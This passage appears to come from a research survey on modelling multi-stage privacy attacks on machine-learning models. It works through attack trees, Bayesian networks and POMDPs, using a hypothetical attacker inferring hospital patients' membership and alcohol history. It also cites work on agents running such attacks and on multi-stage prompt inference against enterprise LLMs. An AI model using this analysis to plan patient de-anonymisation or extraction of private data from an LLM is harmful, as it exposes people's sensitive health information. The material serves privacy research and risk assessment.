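- OR node: 1 − ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ), counting only the parents that are true, and 0 if none are.

An attacker who meets all the preconditions can therefore still fail. Poolsappasit and colleagues give this as the main difference from a classical attack graph.

Take a new example, in which an intruder has a 60% chance of taking over a hospital's web server and, independently, a 30% chance of stealing a staff password. From the web server, the intruder has a 50% chance of getting into the patient database. With the password, the chance is 80%. The database is an OR node with this table:

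| Controls web server | Has password | Chance of this combination | Chance of reaching the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.28 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last entry is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives 0.21 + 0.096 + 0.162 = 0.468, so the intruder has about a 47% chance of reaching the database.

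Defenders can also use the graph to update probabilities after an incident. Suppose they find proof in a log that the intruder got into the database. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the intruder controls the web server rises from 60% to 0.372 / 0.468, or 79%, and the probability of a stolen password rises from 30% to 55%. If the defenders then confirm that the intruder controls the web server, the probability of a stolen password falls to 44%, because control of the web server may be enough to explain the break-in.

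These results are only as accurate as their inputs. Poolsappasit and colleagues derive the difficulty of each exploit from a public scoring system for software flaws, and rely on the network administrator to judge how likely an attacker is to start at each entry point.

The 47% is a defender's estimate of the probability that a step will succeed. It doesn't mean the intruder gets 47% of the database, or records that are 47% likely to be real. After the attempt, the intruder is either in the database or not, and can find out by opening a file. The simulation by Nyberg and Johnson separates the defender's uncertainty from the actual outcome. Every attack step has the value 0 or 1, and the attacker acts on the true values. False positives and false negatives occur only in the defender's alarm system, which sometimes misreports a step. In membership inference, the attacker has to work with these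 errors.

### Applying the tools to machine learning

*Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Nguyen, 2017) adapts the seven stages to attacks on the models that security teams use to spot malicious activity. The attacker finds out what kind of model the team uses, designs a set of test queries, and sends a first batch of them. In the exploitation stage, the attacker copies the model and uses the copy to recover information about the original's training data. In the equivalent of the installation stage, the attacker feeds the original model misleading data until it lets attacks through. The last two stages are the same as in an ordinary intrusion.

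To demonstrate the idea, Nguyen trained an image classifier on IBM's public demonstration service, with cats standing for normal traffic and lionesses for attacks. A hypothetical attacker queries it with six pictures of each and builds a second model from the answers. The attacker tests intermediate cases, such as bobcats, on the second model before sending them to the original classifier. Nguyen doesn't measure how often this works.

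The privacy attacks fit the exploitation stage poorly. Copying a model is a matter of degree, and Nguyen notes that a copy with 90% accuracy may be good enough for an attacker and take far fewer queries than a perfect one. An attacker can't simply read off who was in the training data, because the scores of members and non-members overlap, and even LiRA makes mistakes. Nguyen claims otherwise, writing that a model recognises an image from its training data with 100% confidence and never gives any other image that score. A privacy attacker also doesn't need the later stages. The hospital attacker never has to install anything or take control of a computer.

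Evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples to fool a model, are a better match for these tools. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, draw trees for them with separate nodes for machine learning and for conventional steps. For example, an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign needs a method of designing misleading stickers, but also has to get information about the model and put the stickers on the sign. They calculate the probability of an attack like this:

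- For each method of altering inputs, multiply the error rate it causes in tests by a factor between 0 and 1 for how easy it is to use.
- If several methods are available, take the highest result, on the assumption that the attacker picks the best one.
- For the conventional steps, multiply their probabilities.
- Multiply the results for the two kinds of step to get the probability for one scenario.
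- Combine the scenarios in a weighted average, with larger weights for those that attackers are more likely to use.

If a method fools the model 80% of the time, has an ease factor of 0.7 and needs two conventional steps with a 10% chance of success each, the scenario has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0056. Because the attacker chooses one option instead of trying them all, the options are combined using the maximum or the weighted average instead of the standard OR rule.

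Yamaguchi and Aoki applied the method to classifiers for road signs, chest X-rays and pictures of clothing. They used the clothing classifier to compare defences.

| Defence | Estimated probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
| Training the model on altered images | 0.00158 |
| Making it harder to get query access | 0.00054 |
| Blocking accounts that send too many queries | 0.000028 |
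| Training on altered images and blocking accounts | 0.000013 |

On its own, training on altered images made matters worse. It stopped most attacks that work through a copy of the model, but it made the classifier easier to fool with one method that queries the model directly, which was the easiest scenario for attackers. Blocking accounts prevented that attack, so combining the two defences worked best.

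The absolute figures mean little because Yamaguchi and Aoki measured the error rates on only 50 images and assigned the conventional steps probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. They modelled harder query access by halving the probability of that step, so its benefit also follows directly from their assumptions. But the machine learning nodes suit an attack tree, because an evasion attack either fools the model or doesn't, and an attacker who can see the model's answer can tell whether it worked.

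Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, study attackers who use AI to break into networks, so their subject is attacks with machine learning models, not attacks on them. They decided against attack trees because no single network is typical, data about specific networks are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. Instead, they list the ATT&CK tactics that an attack needs and treat each one as a success or a failure. If *s*ᵢ means that tactic *i* succeeds, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

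P(*s*₁) · P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) · P(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂) · …

For example, if three tactics have conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.36 that all three succeed. The tactics don't have to be independent. To make the estimates easier, Murray and colleagues asked experts to consider only the previous tactic each time. This gives the same answer if each tactic can succeed only when all the earlier ones did, as in a kill chain.

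Where an attacker has several techniques for one tactic, the model uses the OR rule if the attacker can try them all, and a separate "choice" rule if the attacker can try only one. Its stated omissions are partial success, such as stealing some of the data, and tactics that improve the attacker's chances without being necessary. Many chains of privacy attacks depend on such tactics.

### The hospital chain as an attack tree

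In the running example, the attacker's goal is to learn which people in the billing file have the illness and a history of alcohol dependence. As an attack tree, the goal is a sequential AND of three subgoals:

- Prepare the attack (AND)
  - Get the billing file
  - Get access to the API
  - Collect public hospital records and train shadow models on them
- Find the training patients (sequential AND)
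  - Estimate the share of women in the training data
  - Query the API about all 10,000 people, with both values of the alcohol field
  - Decide who was in the training data
- Guess the alcohol field for each person flagged (OR)
  - See which value makes the model surer of the person's length of stay
  - Impute it from the illness and the billing file

The steps that involve obtaining data or access are like the steps of an intrusion. The attacker either has the billing file or doesn't, and the API either accepts 20,000 queries from one account or cuts it off. If the API cuts the account off after 5,000 queries, the step has partly succeeded, and the attacker knows which people are left to query.

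The estimate of the share of women may be wrong by two percentage points or by twenty, and how large an error matters depends on what the attacker does with it, so it can't be recorded as simply a success or a failure. Attack trees also have no standard symbol for a step that only improves the odds of another step succeeding, as this estimate does for the membership attack. An AND would wrongly make the estimate a requirement for finding the training patients, and an OR would wrongly make it a substitute for the membership attack.

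Deciding who was in the training data is even harder to reduce to yes or no. An attack that flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members produces a list of 20 training patients and nine other people, and misses the other 980 training patients. An analyst could call the step a success if, say, at least two thirds of the people flagged are members. But this cut-off would be arbitrary, and the attacker couldn't check whether the attack had met it, because they don't know which names are wrong.

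Guessing the alcohol field always produces an answer, and some answers will be right by luck. The OR rule is also misleading here. If the model indicates one value and imputation indicates the other, the attacker has to choose between them, and the rule would count the step as a success even if the attacker chose the wrong one. An intruder entering a building doesn't have this problem, because a second way in can only help.

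## Why an inference stage differs from an intrusion stage

An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but the hospital attacker finishes the membership stage with a list of names and can't tell which are wrong. This causes most of the difficulty in drawing the hospital chain as an attack tree.

### Beliefs instead of capabilities

A successful intrusion stage gives the intruder something to use, such as a password or control of a machine, whereas a membership attack gives a score for each person. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which introduced LiRA, Carlini, Chien and colleagues point out that all the attacks they study produce a continuous score. The attacker must pick a threshold to turn that score into a yes or no.

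LiRA's score is a likelihood ratio, so a score of 20 raises a 10% prior chance of membership to 69%. Unlike an attacker with a stolen password, an attacker using LiRA can choose how reliable the stage will be by setting a threshold on this score. A high threshold gives a short list that is mostly right, and lowering it lengthens the list but may make it mostly wrong.

Later evidence can also lower an attacker's confidence. Suppose a first signal, with a likelihood ratio of 20, has raised a patient's chance of membership from 10% to 69%. The attacker then queries a second model trained on the same patients and gets an answer that is ten times as likely for a non-member as for a member. If the two signals are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the chance of membership falls to 18%.

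The attack graph method of Ammann and colleagues can't represent the withdrawal of a conclusion, because its list of conditions only grows. In the hospital chain, the attacker might have to remove "this patient was in the training data" from the list, along with the guess about alcohol that depended on it. The attacker's saved answers keep accumulating, but the conclusions drawn from them can change.

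### No signal of success

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer points out that a reconstruction attack can produce a recognisable picture without proving that the picture was in the training data. An attacker without that data has no numerical rule for deciding whether it was. They could run a membership attack on the picture, but that adds another stage that can go wrong.

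Attackers may not know how often they are wrong. In their re-test of LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer trained 256 classifiers of small photos and used each in turn as LiRA's target. The attacker set the threshold using the other 255, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When the classifiers had been trained to avoid overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. The attack was probably close to the intended rate on most models and far off on a few. An attacker with only one target can't tell whether it is one of those few. Earlier evaluations avoided the problem by setting the threshold with the target's own labelled data, which real attackers don't have.

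An intruder who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 99%. In an inference attack, repeating a query usually adds nothing, because the same model usually returns the same answer for the same record.

A query also need not change the system. Salem and colleagues write black-box access as a function that takes a record *x* and returns θ(*x*), the model's answer. To represent a query limit, they add a counter *q*:

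*q* ← *q* + 1; if *q* ≤ *N*, return the most probable label; otherwise return nothing

An inference stage changes the query counter but not the model θ. Defenders can search a computer for malware that an intruder left behind, but a membership attack leaves nothing in the model to find. The attacker can save the answers and analyse them again years later with a better method, even if the hospital group has withdrawn the model by then. The operator can still notice the queries, since 20,000 requests from one account would stand out in a log, but could not tell from the log what the attacker concluded.

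### Errors that travel together

The hospital attacker uses the same API responses to decide who was in the training data and to guess the alcohol field. Suppose a man who wasn't in the data resembles a training patient with a history of alcohol dependence. When the attacker fills in "yes" for alcohol, the model predicts his length of stay with unusually high confidence. The attacker therefore flags him as a member and guesses "yes" for alcohol, and both conclusions are wrong because of the same chance resemblance. The attacker might even count this evidence twice, by taking the clear alcohol result as confirmation that the man was in the data.

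Errors about different people are linked too. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat memorisation as a causal effect. If *Y*(1) is a record's membership score when the record is in the training data, and *Y*(0) is its score when it isn't, the average effect is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

A given model is trained either with a person's record or without it, so only one of the two scores exists and nobody can directly observe the record's effect on that person's score. Evaluators can estimate the average effect by training many models with and without particular records. Within a single model, records interfere with one another because adding one changes the model used to score all the others.

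An attacker targets a single model, so the precision of their whole list of suspected members may be high or low depending on that model. In one part of the LiRA re-test, precision averaged 71% when one candidate in ten was a member, but the standard deviation between target models was 30 percentage points. The average could therefore be far from the precision of an attacker's own list.

### Some records are much easier to attack

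An attack's average accuracy can hide large differences in how well it works on different people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

In their test of the loss-threshold attack on a photo classifier, the attack was right about 60% of the time when half the photos were members. But for the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as non-members, it was always right. Such an attack can rule out non-members but can't pick out members. Ruling out non-members would barely help the hospital attacker, because removing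 100 certain non-members from the list of 10,000 would raise everyone else's chance of membership only from 10% to 10.1%.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give an extreme example, "name and shame", in which an algorithm outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely, yet in a test on 10,000 records an attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.0001. Adding more records to the test would make the algorithm look even safer.

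Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that the records still vulnerable in models that don't overfit are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples. A patient whose stay was far longer than usual for their age might therefore be at higher risk than average.

Chance also affects which photos LiRA flags. In the LiRA re-test, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. Of the 4,833 photos flagged in at least one run, only 367 were flagged in all 12. This variation is a problem for a developer who wants to find and protect the exposed patients before releasing a model, but it matters less to an attacker, who targets one fixed model. A patient whom the attack correctly identifies on that model is exposed, even if the attack would have missed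 them after retraining.

### Where the contrast is overdrawn

Intrusion stages also fail at random. A password guess may be wrong, and an exploit may crash the program it was meant to take over. Intruders can lose access when an administrator resets a password, and a decoy server can make them think they have succeeded. Much of an intruder's reconnaissance is also inference, such as guessing which version of a program a server runs.

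The results of some inference stages are easy to check. An attacker who extracts a phone number from a language model can call it. An attacker who copies a model can send a few new records to the copy and the original and compare the answers, as long as the original's API still accepts queries.

The important difference for a chain is whether the attacker can easily check a result before relying on it. An intruder finds out at once that a password has failed and doesn't build on it, but a hospital attacker who flags the wrong person gets no such signal and can go on to guess that person's history of alcohol dependence.

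### The hospital chain in numbers

Suppose the hospital attacker can run the membership attack with either a loose or a strict threshold. The loose threshold flags 60% of members and 30% of non-members, while the strict one flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. The billing file contains 1,000 members and 9,000 non-members.

Suppose also that the attribute attack guesses the alcohol field correctly for 90% of members and 70% of non-members, and that imputation without the model is right for 70% of both groups. The 90% is generous, because black-box access added at most five percentage points to imputation in Jayaraman and Evans's census and hospital experiments.

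| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 2,700 | 9 |
| Precision | 18% | 85% |
| Correct alcohol guesses about flagged members | 540 | 45 |
| Correct alcohol guesses about flagged non-members | 1,890 | about 6 |
| Flagged people whose alcohol guess is correct | 74% | 87% |
| Flagged people who are members and whose alcohol guess is correct | 16% | 76% |

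The attack is right 74% of the time, but an attacker who never queried the model would be right 70% of the time. Most of the correct guesses with the loose threshold are about people who were never in the training data. The model adds 20 percentage points for each member, but members make up less than a fifth of the list.

An analyst applying the AND rule for attack trees would multiply the true positive rate by the accuracy on members and get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This is the probability that the chain flags a given training patient and also infers their alcohol history correctly, so it is useful to a patient who wants to know their own risk. But it leaves out the 2,700 false positives, so the attacker can't use it to judge how reliable the list is. For the strict threshold, the product is only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which makes the strict attack look twelve times worse even though its list is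 far more reliable.

The better threshold depends on how much a mistake would hurt the attacker. Someone advertising a treatment clinic might be happy with the loose list, since people on it are nearly twice as likely to be training patients as people in the billing file generally. A blackmailer would probably want the strict one.

If *π* is the precision of the membership stage, and *a* and *b* are the attribute attack's accuracies on members and non-members, the share of correct alcohol guesses is

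*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*

This assumes that, within each group, the alcohol guess is equally likely to be right for flagged and unflagged people. But the members who are easiest to flag may also be the ones whose attributes leak most, because the model has memorised their records. If the attribute attack were right about all 50 members on the strict list, the share would rise from 87% to 95%. On the loose list, being right about all 600 members would raise the share only from 74% to 75%, because most people on that list are non-members.

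The dependence could also work the other way. The members who are easiest to flag are often outliers, and general correlations predict unusual people's attributes poorly. If the attribute attack were right about only 75% of the members on the strict list, the share would fall to 74%. A reliable calculation therefore needs the attribute attack's accuracy on the people who are flagged, but published experiments usually report its accuracy on everyone.

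### Base rates and the 95% test

The same attack becomes less reliable when members are rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 people in the billing file were members, the strict threshold would flag about five members and ten non-members, and its precision would fall from 85% to 34%.

If a share *p* of the candidates are members, reaching the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require takes

TPR / FPR ≥ 19(1 − *p*) / *p*

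The ratio has to be at least 19 if half the candidates are members, 171 if one in ten is, and 1,881 if one in a hundred is. The strict threshold's ratio is 50, so it would pass in a balanced test but fails on the hospital list.

In the LiRA re-test, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured how much this matters. The next table gives their results for the strongest version of LiRA on classifiers of small photos, with about 25,000 members and a target false positive rate of 0.001%. The last three columns give precision for different shares of members among the candidates.

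| How the classifier was trained | Accuracy on new photos | Members found | Half | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With more precautions against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With precautions, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The better classifiers were also harder to attack. On the best one, LiRA found only about 21 of the 25,000 members. This is the strongest evidence that membership attacks are less dangerous in practice than early studies implied, because LiRA is a powerful attack and the models were accurate. But these classifiers were trained on thousands of photos. A hospital with 1,000 patients may find overfitting harder to avoid, and may have no suitable pretrained model to start from.

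### Is membership inference a realistic threat?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership attacks can almost never reveal anything with certainty. A person can plausibly deny that a matching record is theirs unless the training data cover the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. Jebreel and colleagues call this the "membership paradox".

An attacker with data on everyone might still learn someone's income, but only if all the matching records show similar incomes. People who share a few facts often have different incomes.

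The argument holds if the attacker needs certainty, but it is weaker against an attacker who has a list of the population. The billing file covers everyone the hospital group has treated. If nobody else in it shares a woman's age, district, type of admission and length of stay, the attacker won't confuse her with another patient. The membership attack may still be wrong about her, but its precision can be high even if the training data don't cover everyone.

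Jebreel and colleagues also set four conditions for the attacks themselves and checked whether 13 well-known attacks met them. These attacks had been tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Little overfitting | Accuracy on training data at most 10 percentage points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
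| Competitive model | Accuracy on new data within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| Reliable inference | At least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 combinations |
| Reasonable cost | No more than one extra model, and a moderate number of queries and amount of computing | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Two attacks met three, both on classifiers of handwritten digits. One failed only because it needed 50 extra models. Its precision was perfect, but it identified just one member. The other failed only on reliability.

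Much of this evidence shows that researchers tested attacks on poor models, which doesn't prove that the attacks would fail on good ones. The conditions are also harder for a small organisation to meet than they look. A newer attack called RMIA had perfect precision on a photo classifier with little overfitting, but the classifier didn't qualify as a competitive model because its accuracy was 92.4% and the best published figure was 99.5%. Hospitals often can't match the best published result either, and may deploy a less accurate model anyway.

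The cost condition depends on the size of the model. Training 256 copies of a large image classifier takes a lot of computing power, but a simple model of 1,000 patients might take seconds to train. AI agents can also do some of the work. *AutoMIA* (2026) describes earlier systems in which agents ran inference attacks on their own and refined their queries. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* uses a shadow-model attack as a task for agents because they can carry it out from a command line without access to the model's internals.

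A shortage of data may be a bigger obstacle. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, where the "model" is just an average, any successful attack needs many more records from the population than the model was trained on. In such a setting, the hospital attacker would need far more than 1,000 public records. According to the same paper, existing attacks may not use everything an attacker knows, so tests based on them could also underestimate the risk.

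Other researchers hold that an attack can succeed without working on many people. Carlini and colleagues consider it a success if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset. *ImpMIA* (2025) likewise calls it a severe breach to reliably recover a small subset of members. Aerni and colleagues argue that a person whose own record leaks won't care whether the model also exposes 0.1% or 10% of the others.

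Aerni and colleagues measured the risk to the most exposed people by planting atypical records, such as mislabelled photos, in the training data and attacking those records. With this method and stronger attacks, they found that earlier evaluations of five defences had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. Mislabelled photos are close to a worst case, so the result is little help in estimating how many real people are exposed.

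Both sides cite a standard in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, that covers the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. Jebreel and colleagues use it to rule out attacks that require too many resources. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) cites it to support measuring how many members an attack can identify with few false positives.

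The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what counts as harm. In the LiRA re-test, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues accept that an attack with moderate precision can still give an attacker leads to investigate. Domingo-Ferrer co-authored the study by Khalil and colleagues that found vulnerable outliers in models that don't overfit. The sceptics are right that a flag is poor proof of membership and that good training removes most of the risk for most people. But plausible deniability doesn't help a patient whom an insurer quietly turns down, or the nine people on the strict list who were never in the training data but may be turned down too.

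The sceptics' tests also assume that everyone starts with the same chance of membership, but an earlier stage in a chain can change those chances. Property inference might correctly reveal that half the training patients come from a district with 1,000 people in the billing file. About 25 of the 59 people on the strict list would then live in that district, and precision among them would be 98%. This passes the 95% test, although the membership attack is no better than before. If the estimate for the district is wrong, the attacker will trust those names too much, and the model's answers to the membership queries may not reveal the mistake.

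## Models that carry uncertainty from stage to stage

If the hospital attacker's property estimate might be wrong, the attacker should put less trust in the membership results that depend on it. To calculate how much less, an analyst needs a model in which each stage passes a probability to the next. With a Bayesian network, the analyst can calculate how probable each hypothesis is after a given set of results. With a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the analyst can also work out which queries the attacker should make next. Quantitative information flow measures how much a system's outputs would reveal to the best possible attacker.

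### A Bayesian network for the hospital chain

Suppose half of the 10,000 people in the billing file are women, and the attacker thinks the 1,000 training patients are either 80% women or 20% women, with equal probability. In the first case, 800 of the 5,000 women in the file are in the training data, so each woman has a 16% chance of membership. In the second case, her chance is 4%. Her chance before any attack is the average of the two, 10%.

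The network for one woman has four nodes: the true mix of the training data, the property attack's report, her membership, and the membership attack's result for her. Arrows run from the mix to the report and to her membership, and from her membership to the membership result. The analyst has to supply the starting probabilities and the error rates of both attacks. Unlike a Bayesian attack graph, whose nodes represent what an intruder controls, this network includes two facts that the attacker never observes, the true mix and her membership.

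Suppose the property attack is right 80% of the time, whichever mix is true, and reports 80% women. Each woman's chance of membership becomes

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4% = 13.6%

The membership attack then flags her. With the loose threshold from the previous section, it flags 60% of members and 30% of non-members, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds double from 0.157 to 0.315, which is a probability of 24%.

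| How the attacker treats the property report | Before the flag | After the flag |
|---|---|---|
| As 80% reliable | 13.6% | 24% |
| As certain | 16% | 28% |
| As certain, and the report is wrong | 16% (should be 4%) | 28% (should be 8%) |

Ignoring the uncertainty makes little difference on average, but when the report is wrong, an attacker who ignores it overestimates the woman's chance by a factor of more than three.

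A network also carries evidence backwards, so the membership stage can correct a mistake in the property stage. One flagged woman raises the probability of the 80% mix only from 80% to 82%, but the results for all 5,000 women could be enough to identify the mix. The attacker should expect about 1,740 flags if the training data are 80% women and 1,560 if they are 20% women, with a standard deviation of about 33.

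This correction relies on accurate error rates. If the attack actually flags 33% of this model's non-members, the attacker will see about 1,700 flags even when only 20% of the training patients are women, and the network will assign a high probability to the wrong mix. Comparing the flags for women with the flags for men would help, because an error that affects both groups equally mostly cancels out.

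### Entering an uncertain result

Standard Bayesian inference requires exact observations, as *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out, and an attack often returns a score. Judea Pearl's solution, virtual evidence, adds a child node to the uncertain variable. The analyst treats this extra node as observed and fills its table with the probability of the observation under each value of the variable. If *y* is the uncertain variable, λ(*y*) is the probability of the observation when *y* is true, and *x* is whatever the analyst wants to know, then

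P(*x* | observation) = Σ_y λ(*y*) P(*x*, *y*) / Σ_y λ(*y*) P(*y*)

Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, work through a case in which the network gives a symptom a probability of 0.3 and an uncertain observation supports it with 0.8. The result is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

An older alternative, Jeffrey's rule, replaces the current belief about *y* with the new probabilities and then updates everything else to match. The standard example is someone who looks at an object by candlelight and changes their opinion of it. Virtual evidence suits evidence such as a medical test with known error rates, according to *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018). *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) treats the two methods as separate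 kinds of updating, and they can give very different answers.

Suppose the hospital attacker trains a shadow-model classifier on equal numbers of members and non-members, and it gives a patient a score of 0.69. Under Jeffrey's rule, the patient's chance of membership becomes 69%. Treated as virtual evidence, the score is a likelihood ratio of 0.69 / 0.31, or 2.2, which raises a 10% chance to 20%. The 20% is right if the classifier's scores are accurate on balanced data, because the scores don't reflect how rare members are on this list. But if an attack's score already accounts for the 10% base rate, treating it as virtual evidence counts the base rate twice.

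Virtual evidence can still produce poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance don't happen about 70% of the time. Rabaey and colleagues estimated patients' symptoms from medical records in table form and from a neural network that reads doctors' notes. They added a "consistency node", a module trained to set how much weight each source gets. For one patient, the estimated chance of breathlessness was 63% from the note alone, 78% from the Bayesian network with virtual evidence, and 89% with the consistency node added. The node improved calibration overall, especially when a note left something out, but the 10,000 patient records were simulated. A privacy attacker could train a similar module on shadow models, for which the attacker knows the right answers.

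### Counting the same evidence twice

A membership flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 10% chance of membership to 18%. If a second attack on the same model flags the person only because it uses the same signal, the chance should stay at 18%. An attacker who treats the two flags as independent would raise it to 31%, and with ten such flags the same mistake would raise it to 99%.

The attacker can avoid this by asking how much the second flag adds once the first is known:

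ratio for the second flag = P(second flag | first flag, member) / P(second flag | first flag, non-member)

If the second attack repeats all of the first attack's flags, the ratio is 1. If it repeats 90% of the correct flags and 75% of the false ones, the ratio is 1.2, and the chance rises from 18% to 21%.

The overlap between the members that real attacks find depends on what the attacks measure. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compares versions of an attack that use the top one, three or ten values in a model's output. The three-value and ten-value versions found more members in common with each other than either did with the one-value version. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) argues that a mediocre attack can still be valuable in a combination if its signal correlates little with those of the other attacks.

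Two attacks may both flag a patient because the record is easy for any model to predict. Sometimes the network can include a node for how easy the record is to predict, with arrows to both flags, so that it does not treat the flags as independent. LiRA already avoids much of this problem by treating every record separately.

Different people's memberships are also linked, so an exact calculation for the whole list is much harder. Du and colleagues describe a method that uses Gibbs sampling. The attacker starts with a guess about everyone, then repeatedly redraws one person's membership at a time, using the model's answers and the current guesses about everyone else. Du and colleagues prove that the results converge to the true joint probabilities, but the method needs too many rounds to be practical, so they developed their cascading attack as a substitute that takes less computation.

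### Planning which queries to make

A Bayesian network takes the attacker's queries as given. POMDPs add the choice of what to do next, and researchers have used them for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission. A POMDP has these parts:

- **States:** everything that might be true, including facts hidden from the attacker.
- **Actions:** what the attacker can do, and how each action changes the state.
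- **Observations:** what the attacker may see after each action, and how probable each observation is in each state.
- **Rewards:** what each result is worth and what each action costs.
- **Initial belief:** a starting probability for every state.

The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for each belief the attacker might hold.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) gives an example with one target computer and two exploits, one against an antivirus program and one against a message-handling program. Both exploits fail if a protection mechanism called DEP is switched on. The tester knows how the computer was set up 30 days ago but not which updates its user has installed since. The model has 20 states and five actions: two exploits, two scans and giving up. The tester gains 100 points for breaking in and loses 10 for each scan or exploit.

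After a scan shows that the antivirus program is running, the message-handling exploit has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. But if the tester has tried the antivirus exploit and failed, DEP is probably on. The message-handling exploit's chance of success then drops to about 5% and its expected value to −5, so the best policy is to give up.

*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) contrasts this with attack graphs and classical planning, which ignore the attacker's uncertainty. It also describes a simpler model that gives each exploit a fixed probability of success and leaves out the computer's hidden configuration. In that model, a tester whose antivirus exploit failed would learn nothing about the other exploit and would waste time trying it.

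For the hospital attacker, the hidden state would be the mix of the training data, who is in it, and each person's alcohol history. Queries don't change any of this, so after making query *a* and receiving answer *o*, the attacker only has to update the belief *b* in each state *s*:

*b*′(*s*) ∝ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

The rewards determine which queries are worth making. Suppose the attacker gains 10 by approaching a training patient and loses 5 by approaching anyone else, so approaching someone pays only if their chance of membership is above one third. Approaching a woman with a 24% chance would lose 1.4 on average. But the attacker could first query a second model trained on the same patients, using an attack that flags 50% of members and 5% of non-members. If this signal is independent of the first, approaching her only if it flags her is worth

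0.24 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.76 × 0.05 × 5 = 1.01

The query is worth making if it costs less than 1.01. It is worth nothing for someone with a 4% chance, because even a flag would raise that to only 29%, or for someone with a 90% chance, because the attacker would approach them whatever the answer. An attacker with a tight query limit should concentrate on people whose answers could change the decision. If queries cost almost nothing, the attacker can query everyone and decide afterwards, so planning whom to query adds little.

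The drawback of a POMDP is its size. With one yes-or-no fact for each of 10,000 people, it can have up to 2^10,000 states. Penetration testers have the same problem, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of computers. Sarraute and colleagues solved a single model covering up to six computers, although Hoffmann later called anything beyond one computer infeasible. For larger networks, Sarraute and colleagues planned attacks on individual machines and combined the results. In tests small enough to compare with the full model, this method lost 1.96% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% at most. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it took under 37 seconds.

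A privacy attacker could similarly plan for each person separately, but would then lose the links between people that a joint attack exploits. Setting the initial belief is also difficult. Sarraute and colleagues used a simplified model of software updates, and Hoffmann called the question of how to obtain realistic beliefs "still wide open". The hospital attacker at least knows that 1,000 of the 10,000 people are members, but many attackers wouldn't know that.

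### Information gained per query

A simpler planner chooses whichever query should reduce uncertainty most. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, model an attacker who questions a language model connected to a company's private files. Uncertainty about secret *S* after *t* answers is the conditional entropy H(*S* | *O*₁, …, *O*ₜ), measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The next query should have the largest expected information gain,

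I(*S*; *O*ₜ₊₁ | *O*₁, …, *O*ₜ)

If each answer gives *b* bits on average, the attacker needs about H(*S*)/*b* queries to learn the whole secret.

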